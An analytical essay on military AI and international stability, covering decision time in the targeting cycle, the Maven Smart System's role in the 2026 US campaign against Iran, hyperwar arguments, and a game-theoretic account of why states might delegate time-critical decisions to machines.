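# Military AI, the speed of attack and international stability

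## Digitised military systems and the meaning of stability

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks people once thought only a human mind could do, such as recognising a vehicle in an image or picking out a threat from a stream of signals. Armed forces now run it in their sensors, command networks, weapons and cyber operations. Two worries recur in writing on international security. The first is that machines will attack too fast for anyone to judge what is happening and respond sensibly. The second is that the technology is changing so quickly that states will feel less safe, and take more risks, before they can agree on any rules. To weigh either worry, a reader needs to know roughly how a modern force handles information and what strategists mean by stability.

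### From radar echo to damage report

When a warship's radar detects an object, tracking software compares successive echoes to work out where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be in half a minute. This software is rule-based, meaning that it applies rules written by programmers. Engineers understand the physics well enough to put it in equations. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency explains in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin (2019), that machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, has proved less useful than explicit modelling for problems of this kind.

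The ship passes the track over a data link to other ships, aircraft and a headquarters ashore, where more software merges it with their tracks so that one object does not show up as three. Somebody then has to identify the object. An airliner off course and a cruise missile can both look like a small moving dot, and nobody has a simple equation for telling them apart. Machine learning is useful here. Hagström's examples include recognising targets, flagging departures from a learned pattern of normal activity, and sifting through hours of drone imagery. But the method needs a great deal of data, and recordings of real attacks are scarce, while simulated ones are only as realistic as the simulator. A system also behaves unpredictably in conditions outside its model of the world.

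Language models, the programs behind chatbots, came last. They work mostly on text about the contact, and can summarise intelligence reports on the area, answer an officer's questions or draft a set of options. The US Department of Defense was testing them in 2023 and by 2026 had one running in the Maven Smart System, a platform it uses in targeting.

A commander then decides whether to warn, wait or shoot. If the commander orders a shot, a fire-control computer aims the weapon, and afterwards the sensors check again whether the object is still flying. Soldiers call the whole sequence the targeting cycle, or the kill chain.

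Some ships already carry the Phalanx, a gun with its own radar to track incoming missiles and its own computer to aim and fire. In automatic mode, nobody approves individual shots, because a fast missile leaves no time for manual control. Hagström points out that the crew exercises its control beforehand, by making sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target and by following a strict protocol before switching the gun on.

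A decision-support system gathers information and recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. A 2012 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". Phalanx seems to meet that definition. However, Altmann and Sauer (2017) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. They reserve the term for machines that operate for long periods in open, unstructured surroundings and attack many kinds of target, including people. They class a fixed gun that fires at inanimate objects within tight settings as automatic, though they acknowledge a considerable grey area. Hagström considers the difference between automatic and autonomous weapons semantic rather than technical. The Pentagon's definition is more useful where speed is the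 issue, because a gun fixed to a ship's deck removes human decisions from the last seconds of an engagement just as a roaming drone would.

Another common scheme, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) attributes to Human Rights Watch, classifies weapons by the human's role. If a human is in the loop, a person selects and engages the targets. If a human is on the loop, the machine selects and engages them, but a supervisor can override it. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous.

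Cyber operations are a separate category because they act on computers and networks, and they can involve much or little human control. An intruder in a ship's network might blind the radar, delete a track or insert a false one. A crew can therefore have only seconds to make a decision even though no missile has been fired. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the threat to strategic stability, Johnson (2020) lists machine learning as one way to find weak points in networks and manipulate them.

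### The decision cycle and the time left to decide

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms taken from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who spent much of his retirement developing a briefing on how people win fights. Boyd described a contest as each side repeating a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action (the "OODA loop"). On the warship, the radar is used for observation, and identifying the contact is part of orientation. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of the briefings, Boyd (2018) advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle. An opponent who keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed can no longer form an accurate picture of events, and will overreact at one moment and underreact at the next.

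Confusing an opponent is a sound tactic in a dogfight, but it is dangerous between nuclear powers because a confused opponent may overreact and escalate the war. Much of the disagreement over military AI stems from this conflict between winning an engagement and keeping the war small.

The popular version of the idea is also cruder than the original. *Influence strategies*, an essay on Boyd's last briefing, counts the bare phrase "OODA loop" on only five of the 319 slides that preceded that briefing, and Boyd defined it on none of them. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, stresses that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. Soldiers and technologists took up the simple version anyway, and it has become a popular frame for discussing how AI could help forces work faster, according to *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power.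 AI's usefulness is doubtful in the orientation step. Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread makes their involvement more important.

Decision time is what remains for that human judgement once everything else has taken its share:

*decision time = warning time − (detection + checking + communication + execution)*

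Warning time here runs from the moment the defender could first see the threat to the moment of impact, and execution is the time the response takes. In an example with invented figures, a missile comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship at 300 metres a second, which gives 100 seconds of warning. Detection takes 10 seconds, checking 20, passing the track to the commander 15, and launching an interceptor and flying it to the missile 25. This leaves the commander 30 seconds to decide. AI can increase that time. Software that cuts detection to 3 seconds, checking to 5 and communication to 2 raises it to 65 seconds. If the attacker then fields a missile twice as fast, warning drops to 50 seconds. The ship with the software has 15 seconds left for judgement, and the ship without it would be 20 seconds short even if the commander took no time to decide.

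Saving seconds by skimping on a second check of the evidence is no gain, because sound judgement depends partly on that check. Commanders can also use saved time to shoot sooner just as easily as to think. A force is operating at machine speed when its automated steps follow one another faster than a person can review each of them.

### Deterrence, stability and escalation

The danger of a short decision time depends on what each side fears the other might do in that time. Deterrence means convincing an adversary that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from acting, from deterrence by denial, which makes an act too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability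 to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government sure of its second strike can wait for more information, but one that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them early.

Strategic stability has no single agreed definition. Boulanin defines it as states' confidence that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines it more broadly, as a condition in which rivals perceive a stable balance of power and see no need to start or escalate a war unless they intend to. The broader definition fits military AI better, since many of the systems in dispute carry no nuclear weapons. In essence, it means that rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want, though a state may still choose to go to war.

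Altmann and Sauer distinguish crisis stability from arms-race stability, using definitions that the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of Congress, wrote in 1985. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. A weapon reduces it if it gives a side strong reasons to attack quickly, before there is time to collect reliable information and weigh the options. Arms-race stability concerns the build-up of weapons beforehand. One side's deployment reduces it if the other side is likely to respond with its own, provoking a still larger one. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads are the standard Cold War example of a new weapon that reduced crisis stability. They sharply raised fears of a first strike, and with them the pressure to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived.

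Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant threshold. RAND's analysts separate three ways in which it happens:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state knowingly crosses the threshold because it hopes to gain. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state acts on purpose but does not foresee how the other side will take it. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, their leaders having dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China entered the war.
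- **Accidental escalation:** something happens that nobody in charge intended. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, Britain raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but not one taken by someone who doesn't realise it crosses a threshold. Preventing that requires better knowledge of the adversary. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear orders. Software can blur these categories. If a program labels an airliner a missile and a commander who believes it gives the order to fire, an error has caused a deliberate shot. The RAND analysts allow for such mixtures, and note that an accident can set off a deliberate response.

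*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the risk of escalation, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history provides few cases of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. Unwanted escalation is much more common than unwanted war, so evidence that states escalate unintentionally does not show that they often go to war unintentionally.

### A worry older than AI

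Fear of being too slow drove military computing almost from the start. In the 1950s the United States built the Distant Early Warning Line, a network of sensors to detect Soviet bombers, and tried out SAGE, a computer-controlled air defence system meant to shoot them down. Bombers took hours to arrive, but ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes and were far harder to shoot down. Both superpowers therefore automated parts of detection and communication to give their leaders time to launch before the warheads landed. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writing in Boulanin's collection, finds that until the 1980s both seemed reluctant to let machines make higher-level judgements outside narrow tasks such as missile defence. They had reason to be reluctant, because the equipment produced false alarms that people had to catch, including a Soviet one in 1983.

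Almost 50 years ago, in *Speed and Politics*, the French theorist Paul Virilio proposed a science of speed, which he called "dromology". Owen, in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, summarises its central thesis as the idea that power belongs to whoever controls velocity, and above all to whoever gets fastest from identifying a target to destroying it. Virilio also held that this pursuit drives history more than economics or class struggle does. That claim is far too sweeping to test, but the narrower claim about targets resembles what armed forces now want from AI.

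The concern reached diplomats through discussions of autonomous weapons, which states began at the United Nations in 2013, mainly under a Geneva convention on conventional weapons. In 2015 AI researchers called for a ban in an open letter. Much of the debate was about law and ethics, especially whether a machine could tell civilians from combatants and who would answer for its mistakes. Altmann and Sauer warned about speed in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*, just before the third UN expert meeting, and complained in 2017 that stability had still received little systematic attention. A US Defense Science Board study had distinguished autonomy "in motion", as in robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", as in planning and advisory programs. Borrie later drew attention to autonomy at rest, which he thought mattered more for control of nuclear weapons because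 it shapes what human decision-makers believe.

### Two claims about speed

In this debate, "fast" can refer to the speed of action or the pace of development. The first claim is that attacks at machine speed leave people too little time to judge and respond. The second is that military AI changes so rapidly, over months and years, that states become less secure before they can agree on rules.

Either claim could be true without the other. If every navy had the same automated defences and nobody had improved them for twenty years, there would be no race, but the commander in the example above would still have 15 seconds. Cold War treaties similarly capped the number of missiles without reducing their speed. If instead one state got better every year at finding submarines, its rival would see its own second-strike capability shrinking, even if each search took weeks and officers approved every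 step. The rival might then build more weapons or consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop an adversary from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent, so it fits better with the claim about speed of action. Johnson adds that the mere perception that submarines are becoming easier to find could be destabilising, even though experts dispute whether drones could ever find them reliably in the open ocean.

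The RAND analysts left arms races out of their study of escalation because states in a race usually have plenty of time to make deliberate decisions. Anyone who makes the claim about development has to show that AI has changed this. Altmann and Sauer point out that arms races and escalation can also reinforce each other. A race may produce weapons that make crises worse, and fear of a surprise attack may speed up the race, as it did with the development of nuclear submarines.

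Both claims are open to serious doubt. Horowitz observes that militaries want systems that work and leaders dislike limiting their own options, so predictions of reckless automation often assume that states will act against their own interests. The states most confident in their second-strike capability have the least reason to gamble. Johnson is more worried, but still thinks AI amplifies a trend that began with remote sensing, modern communications and data processing, and that would probably have continued without AI. If so, short decision times prove little about AI's effect until someone measures how much AI shortened them.

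## How much faster AI makes military operations

People mean three different things when they say that AI makes armed forces faster. Decision speed is how long a headquarters takes to turn information into an order. Weapon speed is how long a missile or aircraft takes to reach its target. Campaign tempo is how many strikes a force completes in a day and how many days it can sustain that rate. Software in a headquarters mainly changes decision speed. It did not shorten the 37-hour round trip of the B-2 bombers that the United States sent against Iran in 2026.

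The US Air Force came close to measuring decision speed alone in an experiment called DASH 2. Seven teams wrote programs to help battle managers with one task, choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working without them, with accuracy similar to that of people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, of which a commander can use only one or two.

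### One stage among several

Suppose that a force needs 10 minutes to detect a target, 40 to analyse it and 10 to approve the strike, and that the weapon then flies for 60 minutes. The total is 120 minutes. A program that does the analysis in 1 minute brings it down to 81:

*10 + 1 + 10 + 60 = 81 minutes*

The analysis is 40 times faster, but the strike lands only about a third sooner. Even if the analysis were instant, the other steps would still take 80 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part used to take.

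Shortening one stage also makes each of the others a larger share of the total. If the force now keeps armed aircraft overhead, so that the weapon needs 10 minutes instead of 60, the total drops to 31 minutes. The approving officer still takes 10 minutes, but that is now almost a third of the total, up from a twelfth, so anyone trying to cut more time will look at the approval stage next.

AI can increase the number of strikes per day by more than it speeds up each one, because a headquarters can work on many targets at once. A team that needs 40 minutes per target can process 36 a day, or 1,440 if it needs only 1 minute. If one officer still spends 10 minutes approving each target, only 144 get through per day, four times as many as before. The same software can therefore quadruple the number of strikes while making each one only a third quicker, provided that the force has enough sensors,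 aircraft and bombs. To go beyond 144, the force needs more approving officers or shorter approvals.

Real target lists involve more stages than this, and Defense One (2026) describes six. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with a list of places not to hit. Specialists match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners write the war plan, and an operations staff issues orders to the squadrons. AI speeds up some of this work. But the US military still plans its daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET thinks AI could speed up that cycle and the resupply of artillery ammunition. The main obstacle it found was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

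### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrow problem. American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to flag the parts worth looking at. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, now covers most of the targeting cycle. A Washington think tank has published a detailed public account of it, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

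Maven puts feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version in 2024. Image-recognition programs search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label, selects a target and compares the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, estimated that people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

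Maven later gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which can find patterns across thousands of detections. One anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Those multiples are a poor guide to how soon a strike lands. In the example above, analysis ten times faster brings the total down to 84 minutes, and a further fivefold speedup saves only about three more minutes.

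In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that ran urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is a saving in people rather than time, but it matters for tempo because a force that needs 20 people per cell can staff many more cells. Exercises are easier than war, however, because no enemy is trying to corrupt the data.

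### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to CENTCOM. Officials soon presented the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, as proof of what AI could do.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools were cutting work that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the tools and said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled the 13,000 strikes and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds"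 (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He added that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. At a conference that month, officials disclosed that users had consumed 20 billion tokens a day (Breaking Defense, 2026). A token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word, that a language model reads or writes.

These statements deserve some caution because Stanley runs the office in charge of Maven and was arguing for more investment. Neither he nor Cooper said which process went from days to seconds, or where the measurement began and ended. Weapons take longer than seconds to reach targets across Iran, so the figure must describe one or more steps at headquarters, like the 40 minutes of analysis in the example.

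Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, made a more precise claim to senators about a different tool. He said his staff had built it on the first day of the war, when they realised that their aircraft were in danger. The tool converted top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits and drone control stations in 2 to 3 seconds, a job that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. According to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), Conley said he had data indicating that it saved many aircraft, though he gave no number. Iran had by then shot down two crewed American aircraft and reportedly destroyed some 24 Reaper drones. Conley's comparison is useful because the task has a clear beginning and end. The tool also gives crews more time to decide, because a crew that hears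 of a missile battery 20 minutes earlier has 20 more minutes to avoid it.

AI's share of the strike totals is much harder to work out. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the first day at a briefing on 2 March, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. He did not mention AI in his prepared account. He credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, followed by a 30-day build-up that brought in hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling tankers, two carrier groups and a steady flow of munitions. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave. Caine said the build-up was partly meant to reinforce deterrence. A build-up deters only if the other side can see it, so Iran probably had weeks of general warning. Caine attributed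 the surprise on the day to secrecy, and to cyber and space operations that disrupted Iran's ability to see and communicate.

Planners may well have used Maven during those months, so Caine's account does not rule out a large role for it. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the war can't be rerun without Maven, and the available comparisons conflict. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, which took place before Maven existed. If Cooper was comparing similar things, the tenfold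 figure is far too high, and some of the near-doubling must come from better aircraft and weapons and from Israel's part in the fighting.

The pace over time is informative too. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 28 March gives a total of more than 11,000 targets, and the CENTCOM edition of 6 April gives more than 13,000. Together with Caine's figure for the first day and the 5,500 that Cooper announced on 11 March, they give these averages:

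| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 11 March | 4,500 | about 400 |
| 12 to 28 March | 5,500 | about 320 |
| 29 March to 6 April | 2,000 | about 220 |

CENTCOM rounds its totals down, so the averages are rough. The busiest day was the one with the most preparation, and the pace then fell, even though Stanley told Congress that daily AI data consumption had risen eightfold. By 28 March the command had flown more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for every target. Something other than analysis seems to have been limiting the pace by then, possibly the supply of aircraft or munitions, a shortage of worthwhile targets, or a decision by commanders to ease off.

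AI probably made the most difference with dynamic targets, which appear only once aircraft are in the air. Lopez (2026) reports in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* that Caine counted more than 4,000 of them among the 13,000 targets. Nobody can plan ahead for a missile launcher that leaves its shelter at noon and may be gone by one o'clock. The aircraft is already close by, so analysis and approval take up most of the remaining time. Even for these targets, Caine credited rapid command-and-control systems in general, without separating out AI, according to Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13,000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*.

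### What the strikes achieved

When Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that American forces had achieved every objective on schedule. Caine said they had struck about 90 per cent of Iran's weapons factories and destroyed about 80 per cent of its air defences. By July the ceasefire had collapsed. A war that began over missiles and nuclear facilities had become an open-ended fight over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026). The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

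O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, contrasts the early numbers with this outcome. The Newsweek analysis notes that Cooper told Washington in July that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", while Iran went on hitting American forces and tankers. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), which first reported this, the exhausted targets belonged only to a two-week bombing campaign around the strait. Cooper also offered the option of resuming major operations to finish the 20 per cent of Epic Fury's designated targets that the force had never struck. If the 13,000 made up the other 80 per cent, the full list held about 16,000. The United States therefore still had targets to bomb in Iran, but it had run out of targets around Hormuz whose destruction seemed likely to help, and Cooper saw no point in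 continuing that campaign.

Cooper had already described the difficulty to senators in May. American forces had destroyed more than 90 per cent of Iran's 8,000 naval mines, and he said that Iran's ability to stop shipping was much reduced but that shipowners and insurers could still hear its threats (CBS News 2026). Believing that Iran has even a few hundred mines is enough to deter an insurer. In early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, and a British naval monitoring centre had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

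O'Connor blames AI less in his article than the headline suggests. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He says the software helps a force hit as many valuable targets as possible but does not address whether hitting more of them leads to strategic success. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI's help. If he is right, a slower bombing campaign would also have failed, and AI only brought the United States sooner to the limits of what bombing can achieve.

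### Hyperwar and the case for judgement

Some strategists expect much more from speed. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, described their idea of "hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their scenarios, in which swarms of autonomous weapons fight in real time without waiting for human decisions. Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021) explains that in hyperwar, automation collapses the cycle of decision and action and leaves people in control of few decisions. According to a summary by NSI, Allen advised American leaders to make moving quickly through Boyd's OODA loop a critical part of their strategy.

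Allen and Husain argue that human deliberation is the slowest step a force can remove, and that a side that removes it will act several times before its opponent acts once. This takes to its limit Boyd's idea of completing the decision cycle faster than the adversary. Allen and Husain also address safety and call for more explainable systems. But if they are right, a force that insists on human review at most steps will lose to one that doesn't.

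The Iran war is an imperfect test of hyperwar because people approved the strikes, by Cooper's account, and Iran does not appear to have had a system comparable to Maven. The early fighting does offer some support for the idea. Caine said on 10 March that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the start of the war and drone attacks by 83 per cent. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that the pairing of Maven and Claude was reducing Iran's ability to strike back. But planned attacks on known launch sites, or an Iranian decision to save missiles for later, would have had a similar effect.

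In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that human decisions are more than a delay to remove. They reason from economics that when one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for goods used with it, as cheaper coffee raises demand for milk. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as inferring from an image that a building stores missiles. Judgement means working out which action best serves the decision-maker's goals and values. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which similarly makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and both tend to be scarce in war.

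The war in Iran fits this account fairly well. Maven could help to identify a missile store, but someone had to decide whether destroying it would bring the war closer to the outcome Washington wanted. Media reports attribute the bombing of a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war partly to outdated intelligence. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack an opponent's data and judgement, because AI depends on both. They therefore predict uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy rather than the rapid robotic wars that others predict.

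Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives a hypothetical example of such friction. Two allied teams receive the same surveillance feed but have set up their software differently. One fires as soon as the system makes a recommendation, while the other waits for a person to review it. This mismatch delays the strike, duplicates surveillance and wastes fuel, although neither team's software is slow. Lindsay, writing during the war in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), adds that forces which see farther and hit faster have far more information to process. Some of the time that AI saves therefore goes into processing this extra information.

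One objection to Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory is that it dates from before language models entered targeting. A program that interprets an enemy's intentions and drafts courses of action does more than label images. It does work that staff officers used to regard as judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that a model can rank options only once someone has decided what the ranking is for. That is true, but it leaves fewer jobs for humans than it seems to, because a government might settle its aims at the start of a war and leave most later choices to software.

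Faster decisions matter more when the aim is already settled. A crew under missile attack knows it has to stop the missile, so deciding faster helps a great deal, and hyperwar is most plausible in this kind of situation. Reopening a strait, by contrast, requires a government to know what terms it and the other side would accept. In nine months of war with Iran, the United States has had enough software to find targets, but it still has no agreement on the Strait of Hormuz.

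## Why states hand time-critical decisions to machines

A crew that switches its Phalanx gun to automatic mode has delegated a decision. It has given a machine authority to act without a person approving each case. Hardly anyone objects, since a crew that waits for approval may lose the ship. Several scholars think that competition will push states to delegate much larger decisions, including some that every government would rather keep in human hands. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

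1. The side that acts sooner gains an advantage.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each action costs time.
3. A rival can remove that wait from its own forces.
4. Nobody can check whether a rival that promises to keep human approval has really kept it.
5. Each side therefore delegates, even if both would prefer that neither did.

### Versions of the argument

Altmann and Sauer start from armed drones. A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to its operator and waits for a command. A drone that chooses its own targets avoids this delay and can operate without a radio link that an enemy might jam or hijack. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep only general oversight and the decisions where taking a few seconds to communicate or a few minutes to think would not lose the fight. Rivals could catch up quickly because autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy. The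 number of countries with armed drones had already risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Altmann and Sauer conclude that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very probably follow. In *Speed Kills*, Altmann and Sauer (2016) had made this point more bluntly by asking who would allow a "killer robot gap".

Altmann and Sauer also think that swarms of autonomous drones would make it more tempting to attack first. The attacker would risk no soldiers, the drones could be cheap, and a defender would struggle to stop hundreds of them arriving from all sides. A government that faces such a swarm has a reason to automate its response even if it does not want to attack. Altmann and Sauer argue that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing" when stability is under threat, so they want a treaty banning these weapons.

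In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, treats the problem as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he doubts that military AI amounts to an arms race in the usual sense, but fears a competition in speed that leaves everyone worse off. He compares it to poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French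 work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre says he expects machine control to spread from missile defence to whole fronts over several decades.

Michael Horowitz examined the same pressures in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the subject, says autonomous weapons matter for deterrence because they can operate faster and can reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. Horowitz is less sure than Altmann and Sauer that speed is an advantage. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he told a 2018 seminar that fighting at machine speed can make a country win sooner or lose sooner. A government may therefore delegate out of fear of a quick defeat as well as hope of a quick victory. Horowitz,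 Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis if used properly.

### The argument as a game

A simple game shows how two states could both delegate even though neither wants that result. Each state chooses whether to keep human review or automate, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

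| | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human review, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping review. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping review. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to keep review does not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

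Now suppose that automated weapons sometimes hit friendly aircraft or start fights that nobody ordered, and that these accidents cut the lone automator's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps review, A now does better to keep it too, since 3 beats 2.5. If B automates, A should still automate, since 2 beats 1. Mutual restraint has become stable, but so has mutual automation, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will keep review, A should keep it as well when

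*3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)*

which works out as *p* > 2/3. A state therefore has to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival's restraint before its own restraint makes sense.

That threshold depends heavily on how badly the slower side fares. If being slow means ruin, so that the payoff for keeping review against an automated rival falls from 1 to 0, a state should keep review only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. If the state can absorb the first blows and the payoff is 1.8, a little under 30 per cent confidence is enough. If the payoff is above 2, the state should keep review whatever its rival does.

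Real governments decide weapon by weapon rather than once for their whole armed forces, and they can change their minds after watching what others do. Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each side can detect and punish the other's cheating.

### Missiles, armies and swarms

Short-range missile defence fits the premises well. In the earlier example, the ship's commander had 15 seconds left for judgement against the faster missile, even with good software. A missile that covered the same 30 kilometres in 35 seconds would leave no time. Rival navies can automate their guns too, and an outsider can't see which mode a gun is in. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in combat.

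This case is much less worrying than the game. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles does little to threaten a state that has not launched any, so two navies that both automate their guns may be no worse off. They may even be safer, if each has less hope of sinking the other's ships in a surprise attack. Automated defences can still make mistakes, and American Patriot missile batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. The pressure to delegate comes from the missile's speed, and it would exist even if the enemy required human approval for every launch.

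The pressure to hand decisions to machines hardly applies to a slow build-up of ground forces. The build-up before the Iran war took 30 days. In one that long, an officer who takes an hour to approve a movement order adds about 0.1 per cent to the total time, so a rival that automated the approval would gain almost nothing. Large movements of troops and ships are also hard to hide, which gives the other side time to ask what they are for.

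In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz contrasts uncrewed fighters that carry out a mission set by people with an algorithm that runs a whole campaign in the Pacific, choosing the targets, sensors and weapons. The fighters may need to react in a fraction of a second. The algorithm makes more consequential decisions but usually has longer to make them, so the pressure to delegate is stronger for the fighters' decisions.

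An important exception is the crisis Altmann and Sauer imagine, in which two hostile swarms operate close together and either could destroy the other within seconds. A commander who waits for confirmation could lose the whole force, but acting without it could start a war. The premises hold about as well here as they do for missile defence, and the consequences of a mistake are far worse. Governments could avoid much of the danger by keeping their swarms further apart, but an adversary may gain from moving closer.

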